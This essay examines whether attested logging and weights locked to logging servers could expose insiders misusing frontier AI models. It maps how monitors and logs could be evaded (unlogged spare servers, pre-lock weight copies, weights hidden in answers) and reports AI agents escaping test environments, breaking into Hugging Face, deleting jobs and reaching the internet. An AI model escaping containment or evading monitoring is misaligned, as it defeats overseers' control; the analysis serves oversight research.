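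Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a 186-page document from the company, lists further controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the network. These protections are meant to stop criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders from their scope, and says that no frontier AI company yet meets the higher standard that would cover them.

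Some staff also run models internally as a normal part of their work. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* mentions that researchers often evaluate "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public versions' guardrails and which customers never connect to. A plotter would probably prefer one of these.

### One server or every server?

A client can verify this statement:

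*The server on this connection runs program M.*

Oversight of the provider's staff needs a stronger statement:

*Every server that can run these weights runs program M.*

Checking one connection does not establish that every server that can run the weights runs M, and adding more clients does not help. Let C be the set of servers that clients connect to, and W the set of servers that can run the weights. If every client checks every connection, together they establish that every server in C runs M. This covers all of W only if W contains no servers outside C, which clients cannot check because they never see those servers. Better hardware and more frequent checks would improve the evidence about C but not about the rest of W.

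CORDE, the system that records disclosures of user data, addresses a smaller version of this gap. It saves encrypted conversations, and a different server may open them later while the user is offline, so checking the original server isn't enough. Shiina and colleagues therefore have the log keep the decryption key and release it only to servers with the approved measurement and the same log. This gives the user evidence about every server that can open the conversation, including servers the user has never contacted. CORDE doesn't restrict the model's weights this way, so its provider can still run them anywhere.

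### An example with 1,000 servers

Suppose a provider has 1,000 servers that can run its best model. Of these, 960 run the approved logging program and serve customers, while the other 40 serve staff and keep no log.

Every customer's check passes, because each customer reaches one of the 960 servers that use the log. Customers all get valid log receipts and inclusion proofs, and auditors compare roots and find no split view. The log is complete for those 960 servers, but it contains none of the queries that staff sent to the other 40.

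Random testing would work if the provider assigned queries to servers at random. Each test would then have a 4% chance of reaching an unlogged server, and the chance of missing all 40 in 74 tests would be:

0.96^74 ≈ 0.049

An auditor could therefore be about 95% sure of finding the problem with only 74 queries. But the provider decides where queries go, and if it never sends outsiders' queries to the 40 servers, the auditor cannot find those servers this way.

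Attesting a larger fraction of the servers might not help much either. If the 960 servers shared 100 million queries a day equally, each would handle about 1.2 a second. A plot that needed 300 queries would take one server about four minutes. A provider with 999 logging servers and one spare could therefore hide the plot as easily as one with 40 spares.

Something similar has already happened by accident. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 contractors who supplied human feedback for Anthropic's models used a route with a faulty setting. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the setting turned off both the filters that block dangerous biological content and the record of anything those filters would have flagged. It affected about 133 million exchanges. Customers used a different route, so they could not have detected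 the fault by checking their own connection.

Because Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts, it could later search them for harmful biological content using another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the 1,197 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get bad answers, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62. With the 40 servers in the example, there would be no transcripts to search.

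### How much frontier use is internal?

AI companies do not appear to publish what share of their models' queries comes from their own staff, but their statements from 2026 suggest that staff use the models heavily.

In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how fast it develops AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month. Anthropic also estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning Claude completes most of a task while a human supervises.

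A billion decisions in a month is a manageable number to log:

1,000,000,000 ÷ (31 × 86,400) ≈ 373 a second

CORDE's log could handle about 880 records a second, so one small log of that kind could keep up with the average load, even with two records per decision. Busy periods would need more capacity, and one decision might involve several queries to the model. Even so, the capacity needed for logging is probably not a good reason to leave internal agents out.

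Transformer reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed a hundredfold rise, over six months, in the share of its computing power used for AI coding inside the company. The starting share may have been tiny, so the figure is better evidence of rapid growth than of how large the share is now.

Some models have no outside users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes internal deployment, when employees use a model for practical work, as a separate stage before external deployment. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model available to outsiders.

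This may become more common. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep their strongest models for internal use or offer them only for particular purposes such as scientific research. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk summarises that report in *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) and adds that neither company had formally decided to stop releasing new models. If a company kept a model entirely to itself, C would be empty for that model, so there would be no client to refuse anything.

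### What do companies record about their own use?

Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed a fair amount about monitoring (searching activity for signs of trouble) but less about logging (keeping a record that somebody could search later). A company may store queries that it doesn't monitor.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as ai.rud.is describes it, gives the sampling rates for two monitors that examine internal traffic after the fact:

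| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Answer only | 100% |
| Answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Answer only | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Prompt and answer | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and answer | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and answer | 0.02%, inconsistently |

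An executive who wanted advice on seizing power could ask for it in an ordinary conversation, without giving the model any tools. Such a conversation would presumably fall in the last row. If the monitor chose queries independently at that rate, the chance that it would read at least one of 300 queries would be:

1 − 0.9998^300 ≈ 0.058, or about 6%

Even then, the monitor might not raise an alarm, because Anthropic built it mainly to catch AI agents misbehaving, not people asking for advice. Staff can also turn off the monitoring in simple ways that Anthropic describes only in the unredacted version of its report.

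The same report describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored automatically. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted many jobs, which alerted staff to the problem. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because it has no record of what happened. This was apparently an accident, at a company that was trying to monitor its agents, so someone who deliberately avoided the log could presumably succeed too.

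On 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had since extended its offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use with frontier models, and that it was building controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker safeguards. Those controls should prevent mistakes like the one on the cluster, but Anthropic does not claim they would stop an employee acting on purpose. On the main internal platform, one monitor screens every agent action before it happens. The offline system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, according to Mint, and passes about 50 of the highest-priority cases to human reviewers.

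OpenAI monitors most internal and external uses of its frontier models, including every internal deployment that uses tools. An executive's conversation without tools might again be an exception. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* also reports that OpenAI monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model trains by trial and error, as well as evaluations and internal use of its coding tool, Codex.

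OpenAI tested this system by replaying records of the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging evidence that the system can detect runaway agents, but weaker evidence that it would catch executives, who could ask for an exemption in advance.

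Outsiders know about these gaps mostly because the companies chose to describe them. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi, welcomes the company's openness, but only if Anthropic is not "silently omitting the worst of it". Attestation could replace some of the trust this requires with evidence, but only for servers that outsiders can check.

### Is attestation still worth having?

A supporter of the proposal could accept all of this and still want attested logging, because it would make misuse on shared servers harder and protect existing records from later editing. Staff who wanted to avoid the logging would have to set up a separate server, which an inspector could look for.

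Attestation on shared servers does constrain ordinary employees, because an engineer who can reach the model only through an attested server cannot use it without leaving a record. To avoid the log, the engineer would need a copy of the weights, spare chips and probably a colleague's approval. If Anthropic moved its main internal platform to attested servers, the log would cover the work of about 30,000 agents.

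A chief executive could order staff to provide all of these. The main risk to the executive would be that one of them talked. More than two dozen people familiar with the matter spoke to Axios for its November article on unreleased models, so secrets of this kind do leak. But setting up one server takes only a few people, and an executive who could use AI agents for the engineering might need even fewer.

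Protection from later editing would also be valuable, because an insider may not worry about old queries until an investigation begins. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 recorded evaluation runs and found three in which Claude had reached the open internet, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's own records for that count. If those runs had taken place on attested servers with a transparency log, an outsider could have checked that nobody had removed or changed a record. But a log could not have helped with the deleted jobs on the cluster unless that employee's agents had been using it.

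Finding an unlogged server would not prove much at the moment, because unrecorded use can result from carelessness or old instructions, as the contractors' setting and the employee's agents show. For it to be stronger evidence, the company would first have to promise that all use of its frontier models, including research, went through attested servers. An unlogged server would then break that promise, and somebody would have to explain who set it up.

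An inspector could begin with the provider's purchase and rental records, which in the example would list 1,000 servers. The inspector would request an attestation report from each server and match the reports to the list. Each NVIDIA H100 GPU has a unique key, so the provider could not easily pass off one GPU as two. After 960 servers had passed, the inspector would have 40 left to investigate. This procedure is inferred from how attestation works, and no AI company appears to have allowed it.

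A real company would probably have far more than 40 servers left over, because the clusters that train a model can also run it, and could answer an executive's questions the day after a training job. The inspector would have to find out what each machine had been doing, or the company would have to attest its training servers as well. Asad and Grunseid found that protected mode slows training more than it slows answering queries, and a company racing its rivals would be reluctant to accept the delay. The inspector would also need a way to find servers that never appeared in the records.

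Outside inspection has made some progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working without any human knowing, and that they may have had a motive. If agents could do this, people with authority over the servers could presumably do it more easily, though this is an inference from a study of AI agents. The assessment covered February and March 2026, before several improvements in monitoring.

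In November, METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic was developing AI. Anthropic had provided internal data, interviews with researchers and test scores for unreleased models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement that "we redacted a lot", and that this made METR's work harder for others to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR was measuring the pace of research, so it had no particular reason to look for hidden servers.

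Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, they would have access comparable to employees' to internal processes, systems and data. They would be well placed to compare the company's servers with its attestation records. They might still miss a server set up by a few executives, who would presumably hide it from most employees too.

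## Could the model weights be locked to servers that log?

A provider could encrypt its model weights and give the decryption key only to servers whose measurement includes the logging code. This would apply attestation-gated key release to the weights instead of to stored conversations. In the example with 1,000 servers, the 40 that keep no log could not decrypt the weights, so staff who wanted to use the model would have to use a server that recorded their queries.

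The lock works only if the provider's leaders cannot approve a server without a logger, and if nobody has kept a readable copy of the weights. Both conditions are hard to meet.

### How a server gets the key

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains how to protect weights this way. It presents a reference design for others to adapt and does not describe a system that Anthropic runs. The design is meant to stop thieves and hosting companies from copying the weights, so the idea that it could also enforce logging is an inference.

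The provider encrypts the weights with a data key, and then encrypts the data key with a second key that never leaves a key service. The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage. When a server starts, it gets the data key as follows:

1. The server copies the encrypted weights into its TEE and opens an encrypted connection to the key service.
2. The server creates a temporary pair of keys. It sends the key service an attestation report containing the public key, together with the encrypted data key.
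3. The key service verifies the report's signature and looks for the measurement on its approved list. To enforce logging, every program on that list would have to include the logger.
4. If the measurement is on the list, the key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the server's public key, and sends it back. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The server then decrypts the weights inside its TEE. An administrator watching the network could copy the key service's reply but not read it, as with a client's encrypted query.

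Here too, the measurement has to cover the logger and its settings. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how this can go wrong in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Two different programs on the same machine had the same attestation, so a program without a logger could have collected the key. Confidential AI fixed this by giving each program its own identity, and its check also covers the program's startup settings.

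### Has anyone built this?

Several companies have built similar locks since 2025, mostly to protect a model from the customer who hosts it. In September 2026, OPAQUE released an open standard called Weight Custody Manifest. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), OPAQUE tried the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. The standard is still a developer preview. Its public demonstration uses made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but not any real hardware.

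Confidential AI says its Kubernetes system already supports releasing keys only after successful attestation. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes work with the open-source project Tinfoil on a version in which both the model's owner and its user verify the TEE. Red Hat did not promise to turn it into a product.

It is unclear whether any frontier AI company uses such a lock on its own servers. The published designs don't make logging a condition for getting the key. In NVIDIA's reference architecture, the customer decides what the system may log. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish its server software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log customers' data.

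### Who approves the servers?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the key service's policy can in effect decrypt the weights. They consider three places to put the key service. The middle column below is an inference from applying their analysis to logging.

| Where the key service runs | Who could release the key to a server without a logger? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
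| The provider's cloud account | The provider's administrators, or the cloud company | One stolen administrator account could expose the weights |
| A machine the provider owns | Whoever controls that machine | The provider has to build a secure key service and protect its connection |
| Inside a TEE | Whoever can change the list of approved measurements | Some TEEs have no permanent storage for the key |

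A cloud account is the most convenient choice and the easiest to abuse. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a thief who takes over an administrator's account on Amazon's cloud, finds the encrypted weights, and makes a simple policy edit to get access to the key. An executive could order an administrator to make the same edit.

A key service inside a TEE can follow a fixed rule that no administrator can override, but someone still has to approve new versions of the server. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives control of the key policy and the approved measurements to the party whose model needs protection. This makes sense when the danger is a customer who might copy the model, but it also lets the provider's own leaders approve a server with no logger.

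Outsiders could share the decision, but they would need to know that the key service would enforce their choices. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for protected AI systems, the key service runs in a TEE, and users attest it before sending it their policy. A group of key holders could do the same. The service could also record each approval in a public transparency log, so customers could see which programs can load the weights.

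### Three approvals out of five

Suppose five people control the list of approved measurements. Three work for the provider, one is an outside auditor, and one is a regulator. The key service adds a measurement when any three of them sign it.

Five people can form ten different groups of three:

| Members of the group | Number of groups | Could they approve a server without a logger? |
|---|---|---|
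| Three insiders | 1 | Yes, without telling an outsider |
| Two insiders and one outsider | 6 | Only if the outsider agreed |
| One insider and two outsiders | 3 | Only if both outsiders agreed |

Nine of the ten groups include an outsider, but this gives little protection because the provider's leaders can choose the tenth, which has only insiders. As with the trustees of an encrypted log, the number of required approvals must exceed the number of insiders. The provider could require four approvals or replace one of its own key holders with a third outsider.

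| Arrangement | Can insiders act alone? | Can outsiders act alone? | How many holders can be absent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five, with two outsiders | Yes | No | Two |
| Four of five, with two outsiders | No | No | One |
| Three of five, with three outsiders | No | Yes | Two |

Requiring four approvals looks best for logging, although the insiders would then need to persuade only one outsider, and the two outsiders together could block every update. Few companies would agree to have three outsiders, who could approve a program without the company's consent, perhaps one that copied the weights.

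#### What happens if the holders are unavailable?

If the holders only had to approve new software, the key service could keep releasing keys to programs they had already approved. Customers would notice no difference while a holder was on holiday, but the provider might have to wait to install an urgent security fix. If the holders had to take part every time a server started, the provider could not restart its servers after a power cut if too many holders were away.

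The holders also need a way to withdraw approval. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can restart a retired program with a known flaw and exploit that flaw to reach the weights. Staff could also restart an old version whose logger had a bug. A single holder could be allowed to withdraw approval in an emergency, but this would let one holder disrupt the service. Servers already running would probably have to be restarted too, because they would still have the weights in memory.

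Having the holders sign approvals would be safer than giving them pieces of the decryption key. Under secret sharing, any large enough group of holders could reconstruct the key and use it on any machine, without a measurement check. With signatures, the key stays in the key service and the group can only approve a program.

A key service that keeps its key only in a TEE's memory would lose the key if every copy of the service failed, and the provider could then lose an extremely expensive model. A sensible company would want a backup of the key, but whoever held the backup could decrypt the weights without running the logger.

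### Copies made before the lock

The hardest problem is that the provider trains the model, so the finished weights are usually readable on its storage before anyone encrypts them. Even if the key holders are honest and the key service is secure, an executive with a copy made before encryption can use the weights without the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest securing the training servers as well as possible and destroying the readable weights once the encrypted version is ready. Attestation cannot show an outsider that the provider destroyed every readable copy. At best, an attested program could prove that it had deleted one file, and the proof would look the same if someone had already copied that file to a backup drive.

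Training usually produces many copies, because the software regularly saves checkpoints (snapshots of the unfinished model) in case something fails. Late checkpoints may be nearly as capable as the final model. An auditor could search storage records and interview engineers, but this would depend on the company's cooperation.

The problem may shrink over time if the company locks each new model from the start of training. Readable copies of older models would remain, but they would fall behind the best ones. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the owner of a dangerous model might want to keep its weights confidential from the beginning, so that even the owner has no direct access to them.

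### How would researchers use a locked model?

Researchers need to test models, fine-tune them and study how they work. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers answering queries but not research. If the provider kept a readable copy of the weights for its researchers, executives could use that copy, so researchers would need to work on locked weights too. The arrangements below are inferences from that design.

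Evaluation would be fairly easy, since researchers could send their test questions through a logged server. For fine-tuning, they could submit data and settings to an attested training program, which would decrypt the weights inside a TEE, train them further, and encrypt the result under the same lock. The new model, like the original, would run only on servers that log, even if researchers had removed its guardrails.

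Research that needs new code is harder to support. A researcher studying the model's internal calculations might change a program 20 times in a day, and each change would produce a new measurement for the key holders to approve. The provider could instead get approval for one program that ran whatever code researchers gave it, but someone could then write code that copied the weights into its results.

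Limiting the size of the results would slow such a theft. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the program may release one gigabyte of results a day:

1,000 GB ÷ 1 GB a day = 1,000 days

This should leave time for someone to notice. But a gigabyte could hold many of the model's answers, so the program would also have to log any queries that the researcher's code sent to the model. If researchers can run any code they like, it's hard to guarantee that the program would recognise a query.

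### Could a company train a frontier model inside attested machines?

If the weights were never readable outside a TEE, there would be no earlier copy to destroy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention this option but do not explain how to implement it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to verify how companies use AI chips, describes scale as the main obstacle. A frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands of chips. A Blackwell system can now protect eight GPUs at a time, so the survey's statement that protected computing is limited to one is out of date, but eight is still far too few. A run on 10,000 GPUs would need 1,250 such systems, and each would have to verify the others before sharing any weights.

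The encryption between the eight GPUs in a machine does not cover the network between machines. In NVIDIA's architecture for protected data centres, programs have to secure those connections themselves. Training sends huge amounts of data across that network, so encrypting it could slow training considerably.

The 10–13% training loss that Asad and Grunseid measured gives a rough idea of the cost within a machine. If the same loss applied to a run that normally took 90 days:

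90 ÷ 0.90 = 100 days

90 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 103 days

A delay of 10 to 13 days might be acceptable for a dangerous model, but the actual delay for thousands of GPUs could be much longer. No measurements at that scale appear to have been published.

The lock would also have to work on every kind of chip that handles the weights. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the newsletter writer elsiejang1, notes that Anthropic trains and runs models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and argues that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in. If one kind of chip couldn't prove to the key service what it had loaded, the company would have to stop using that chip for the model or exempt it from the lock.

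### Can a provider detect stolen weights in the model's answers?

Someone without a readable copy of the weights might try to steal one from a server that logs. An attacker who controlled the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, for example through the choice of synonyms, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect them.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this. A model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Another computer using the same model, query and seed should choose almost all the same tokens, with a few differing because of rounding errors. When the researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, about 95% of the positions they compared had only one continuation.

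The detection system works in three steps:

1. The provider logs every query and answer, along with its seed and the version of the model.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of these records. It runs each query and answer through the model together and estimates how likely the model was to choose each token.
3. The security team investigates answers with too many unlikely tokens.

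The verification server is cheaper to run than the original service because it can check a whole answer in one pass instead of generating it token by token, and because it needs to check only some answers. If 1% of answers contained stolen data, a random sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

An attacker can avoid detection by using only tokens that the verification server would accept, but this leaves little room for hidden data. A position can carry one bit if the server would accept either of two tokens there, and no data if it would accept only one.

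#### How well does it work?

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They used 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an undetected attacker could use less than 0.5% of the normal capacity for hidden data. The theft would therefore take at least 200 times as long:

1 ÷ 0.005 = 200

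The researchers estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. An attacker might steal it faster by finding prompts for which the model's choices vary more, a possibility the researchers leave for future work.

The paper's abstract puts the false-alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1% of tokens, but the main text gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.01% would produce at least one false alarm in about 5% of 500-token answers, while a rate of 1% would produce one in more than 99% of them. The lower figure is probably correct, since the main text repeatedly gives these rates as percentages.

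#### Why must the log be complete?

The method cannot prove that a provider logs every query, because it assumes this. The verification server can't sample an answer that never reached the log. An attacker could also log the answer the model would normally have given while sending a different one that contains stolen data. An honest customer might notice that the answer didn't match the log receipt, but an accomplice wouldn't report the mismatch.

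An attested server with mandatory logging would help with both problems, since the same measured code would record and release each answer. Verification would then give some protection against an attacker who found a flaw in the software running the model, unless the flaw also gave control of the logger. Mandatory logging could therefore help keep the weights locked.

Locking the weights to servers that log would not help with the most obvious ways to steal them. Rinberg and colleagues list several that their method does not cover, including a developer copying a checkpoint to outside storage with a valid password. An attacker could also copy an encrypted backup and steal the key. A typical encryption key is only 32 bytes, so it would be much easier to smuggle out than a terabyte of weights.

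### Counting chips and watching outgoing data

An inspector who matched attestation reports to an inventory of the company's AI chips, as in the example with 1,000 servers, would have some evidence that no readable copy was in use. This is an inference, and the inventory would have to be almost perfect to be useful. Eight GPUs with 180 GB of memory each could hold a one-terabyte model:

8 × 180 GB = 1,440 GB

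Those eight GPUs would be 0.008% of a fleet of 100,000. Even a perfect inventory of the company's own chips would miss any that an executive rented under another name. The inventory would also need regular updates, because a chip could run the logging program during the inspection and a different program the next day.

Limits on outgoing data could make it harder to move the weights to rented chips. Rinberg and colleagues say that Anthropic already restricts outgoing traffic for this reason. They also suggest letting a message leave the data centre only if it answers an incoming query. If all other traffic from a site were limited to 10 GB a day, sending out a terabyte would take 100 days. Someone could still carry the weights out on a drive, so the site would also need physical searches.

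These limits don't stop someone from using a readable copy of the weights inside the data centre. An executive could run the copy on a spare server there and send out only the answers. At about 2 KB each, the average message size that Rinberg and colleagues assume, 300 answers would total about 600 KB, less than many photographs.

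## Do clients refuse services that fail attestation?

Some clients refuse automatically. The proposal's second assumption is that customers would stop using a provider whose servers failed attestation, but hardly anyone would check by hand before each query. Apple's devices check for their owners. When an iPhone needs a bigger model than it can run, it sends the request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, and only to servers that prove they are running software from a public list. That service exists to protect privacy, so it shows how clients can refuse, but not whether anyone would refuse a service for failing to log.

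### How an Apple device decides

When the service opened in 2024, it ran only on servers with Apple's own chips. As Apple describes it, a request goes through these steps:

1. Apple enters the measurement of each release of the server software in a transparency log.
2. The device asks for servers, and a load balancer suggests a small group that are probably free.
3. The device checks each server's certificate and attestation, and compares the measurement with the releases in the log.
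4. The device encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it.
5. One of those servers decrypts the request, answers it and deletes it.

A server that fails the check cannot read the request, even if the request reaches it. The load balancer cannot read it either.

The check is part of the operating system. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* identifies the background program that enforces it, and Apple has released that program's source code. Apps pass their requests to the system, so an app developer presumably cannot skip the check.

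Users see very little of this. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that summarising a text uses the cloud service, while proofreading it does not. The device doesn't show whether it is using the cloud or a local model, and it has no setting for using only local models. When the researchers tried an expired access token, the device showed only that the service was unavailable. A failed attestation might look much the same, but they did not test one.

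The measured software also restricts Apple's staff. The servers have no remote login, developer mode or general-purpose logging, and they cannot load additional software while running. Only records that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance can leave a server. A query-logging service could make one such record compulsory, though this is an inference from Apple's design.

Apple also hides who sent each request. Requests pass through another company's relay, which conceals the device's network address, and carry a single-use token that does not identify the user. The load balancer therefore can't steer a chosen person to a compromised server. A log meant to expose a plotter would need to include the user's name, but the device could send that inside the encrypted request, where the logging code could read it but the load balancer couldn't. This would make it harder for a provider to send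 auditors to one set of servers and everyone else to another.

### Can outsiders check Apple's claims?

Apple promises to publish the software image of every production release so that researchers can inspect it and compare it with the log. The deadline is 90 days after the log entry or the release of the related software updates, whichever comes first. Devices could therefore use a release for weeks before outsiders could examine it. If a logging service had the same rule, its provider could spend those weeks running a version that didn't log executives' queries, although the published image would eventually reveal this.

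Apple lets researchers run the server software on a Mac and offers up to $1 million for serious flaws, including up to $100,000 for a way to run code that attestation does not cover. Apple (2026) also published a report in which the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over how it sets up the servers, for the year to April 2026.

Dittmar and colleagues still found the service difficult to check. Outsiders cannot reproduce the builds, and the published programs lack symbols, the labels that help a reader work out what each part does. Apple offers no public way to send the service arbitrary questions, so the researchers had to turn off security features on a Mac to do so.

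They then tested the tokens that admit a device to the service. Each device receives a long-lived token and exchanges it for batches of one-time tokens.

| Test | What should happen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Use tokens from a different Mac | The server checks that the two kinds of token belong together | It accepted mismatched tokens |
| Reuse a one-time token | The server rejects it | It accepted the token two to five times |
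| Erase the signature on the long-lived token | The server rejects it | It accepted the token |
| Erase the whole long-lived token | The server rejects it | It rejected the token |

None of these results would let an outsider read a prompt. The missing signature check is still a bad sign for using attestation to prove logging, because the check appears in Apple's published source code but apparently isn't active on the servers. A provider could similarly publish a program that contains a logging function and run it with the function switched off.

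Apple fixed a related weakness in 2026. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), describes a server software flaw that might have let an attacker with a privileged network position obtain sensitive information. *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27* (Wondrasek, 2026), a software company's blog post, reports that the flaw let someone write files while a server was starting. Attestation proved which software was installed but did not measure some configuration files, so a device could presumably have accepted a server whose files had been altered. According to Wondrasek, researchers found the flaw with Apple's tools and received $150,000.

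Dittmar and colleagues also confirmed that the model's answers did not depend on earlier questions. This is weak evidence that the servers forget those questions, because a server could keep a record and never use it. Logging is easier to test in this respect, since customers can look for their own records.

### What changed when Apple moved onto Google's servers?

Until June 2026, Apple made the devices, the server chips and the software at both ends, so an iPhone checking a server relied on Apple's software to verify Apple's hardware and software. That month, Apple announced that it would also run Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes this as the service's first use outside Apple's data centres. The new servers use NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's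 own servers still handle some requests.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several protections that go beyond an ordinary confidential virtual machine:

- For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation rests on at least two roots of trust from independent companies.
- Apple's transparency rules cover the host's firmware and operating system as well as the software inside the virtual machine. Google Cloud says the two companies developed the host software together and made it open source.
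- An append-only ledger lists all the Google Cloud hardware in the service.
- The attested keys stay in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input.

The first two protections address weaknesses that would also affect a logging service. An attacker who extracted Intel's signing key from one processor, as in TEE.fail, would presumably still have to defeat a second company's hardware. Opening the host software to inspection might help with the problem Yin and Wang found on Blackwell systems, where customers could not verify the software that routes traffic between GPUs.

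The hardware ledger is like the inventory an inspector would need to look for unlogged servers, but it lists only machines that belong to the service.

Apple's servers now do some of the checking for the user's device by validating other servers' attestations. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published documents, lists a section on this "transitive trust" in Apple's revised security guide. A logging service would probably need a similar arrangement if its model ran across several machines.

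Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices trust only versions that Apple has approved. If Google changed the software on its machines, Apple's devices should refuse to use those machines. They would accept a change that Apple had approved and entered in the log. The devices are therefore a reasonably independent check on Google, but not on Apple.

The protections were incomplete when the service launched. *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (MacRumors, 8 June 2026) reported that Apple would add them gradually during beta testing. On Apple's forum, a developer asked in *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors* what attestation would show about where a request had been processed, which Apple's announcement did not explain.

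### A client with the reference values built in

Solstone, a journal app from the small company sol pbc, takes a stricter approach to the reference values. The app normally keeps a user's journal on their own computer and runs a small AI model there to organise it. Users with older computers can pay to have the same model run on protected servers in Microsoft's cloud. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes the check the app makes before sending any content or password.

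The app verifies AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh statement of what the machine loaded, and the GPU's evidence. It also refuses processors whose firmware is below a minimum version. If any check fails, it sends nothing and does not try a different service.

The open-source app contains the reference values. Apple can make existing devices accept new server software by adding a release to its log, but sol pbc has to publish a new version of the app, and each user has to install it. Anyone can see the changed values, which would make it harder for a logging provider to secretly give one customer a special version, although most people probably install updates without reading the code.

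Building the accepted values into the app complicates urgent fixes. In November 2026, sol pbc introduced a new server image to fix two security flaws. It kept the old image running while users updated, because older copies of the app would have refused the new one. Even an up-to-date app might still reach a server with the flaws. If a query logger had such a flaw, customers' software could keep accepting the faulty logger during the changeover.

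Solstone is a small example, and its developers are open about what is missing. Nobody outside the company has yet rebuilt the server image or audited the design. The app does not check AMD's list of revoked certificates, so it might accept a key that AMD has withdrawn. There is also no public log of releases outside the company's control, although jer and extro plan to add one and have the app check it. The attestation evidence does not show whether a server belongs to sol pbc or where it is.

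### Do ordinary AI APIs check by default?

Most businesses reach AI models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A developer can write a client in a few lines of code and doesn't have to include an attestation check.

Cohere's encrypted service checks attestation by default. Cohere supplies a small proxy program that customers run on their own machines. Their applications send queries to the proxy, which verifies the server before encrypting and forwarding anything. If the evidence is invalid or the measurements don't match, the proxy refuses the connection. It chooses between the AMD and Intel methods automatically.

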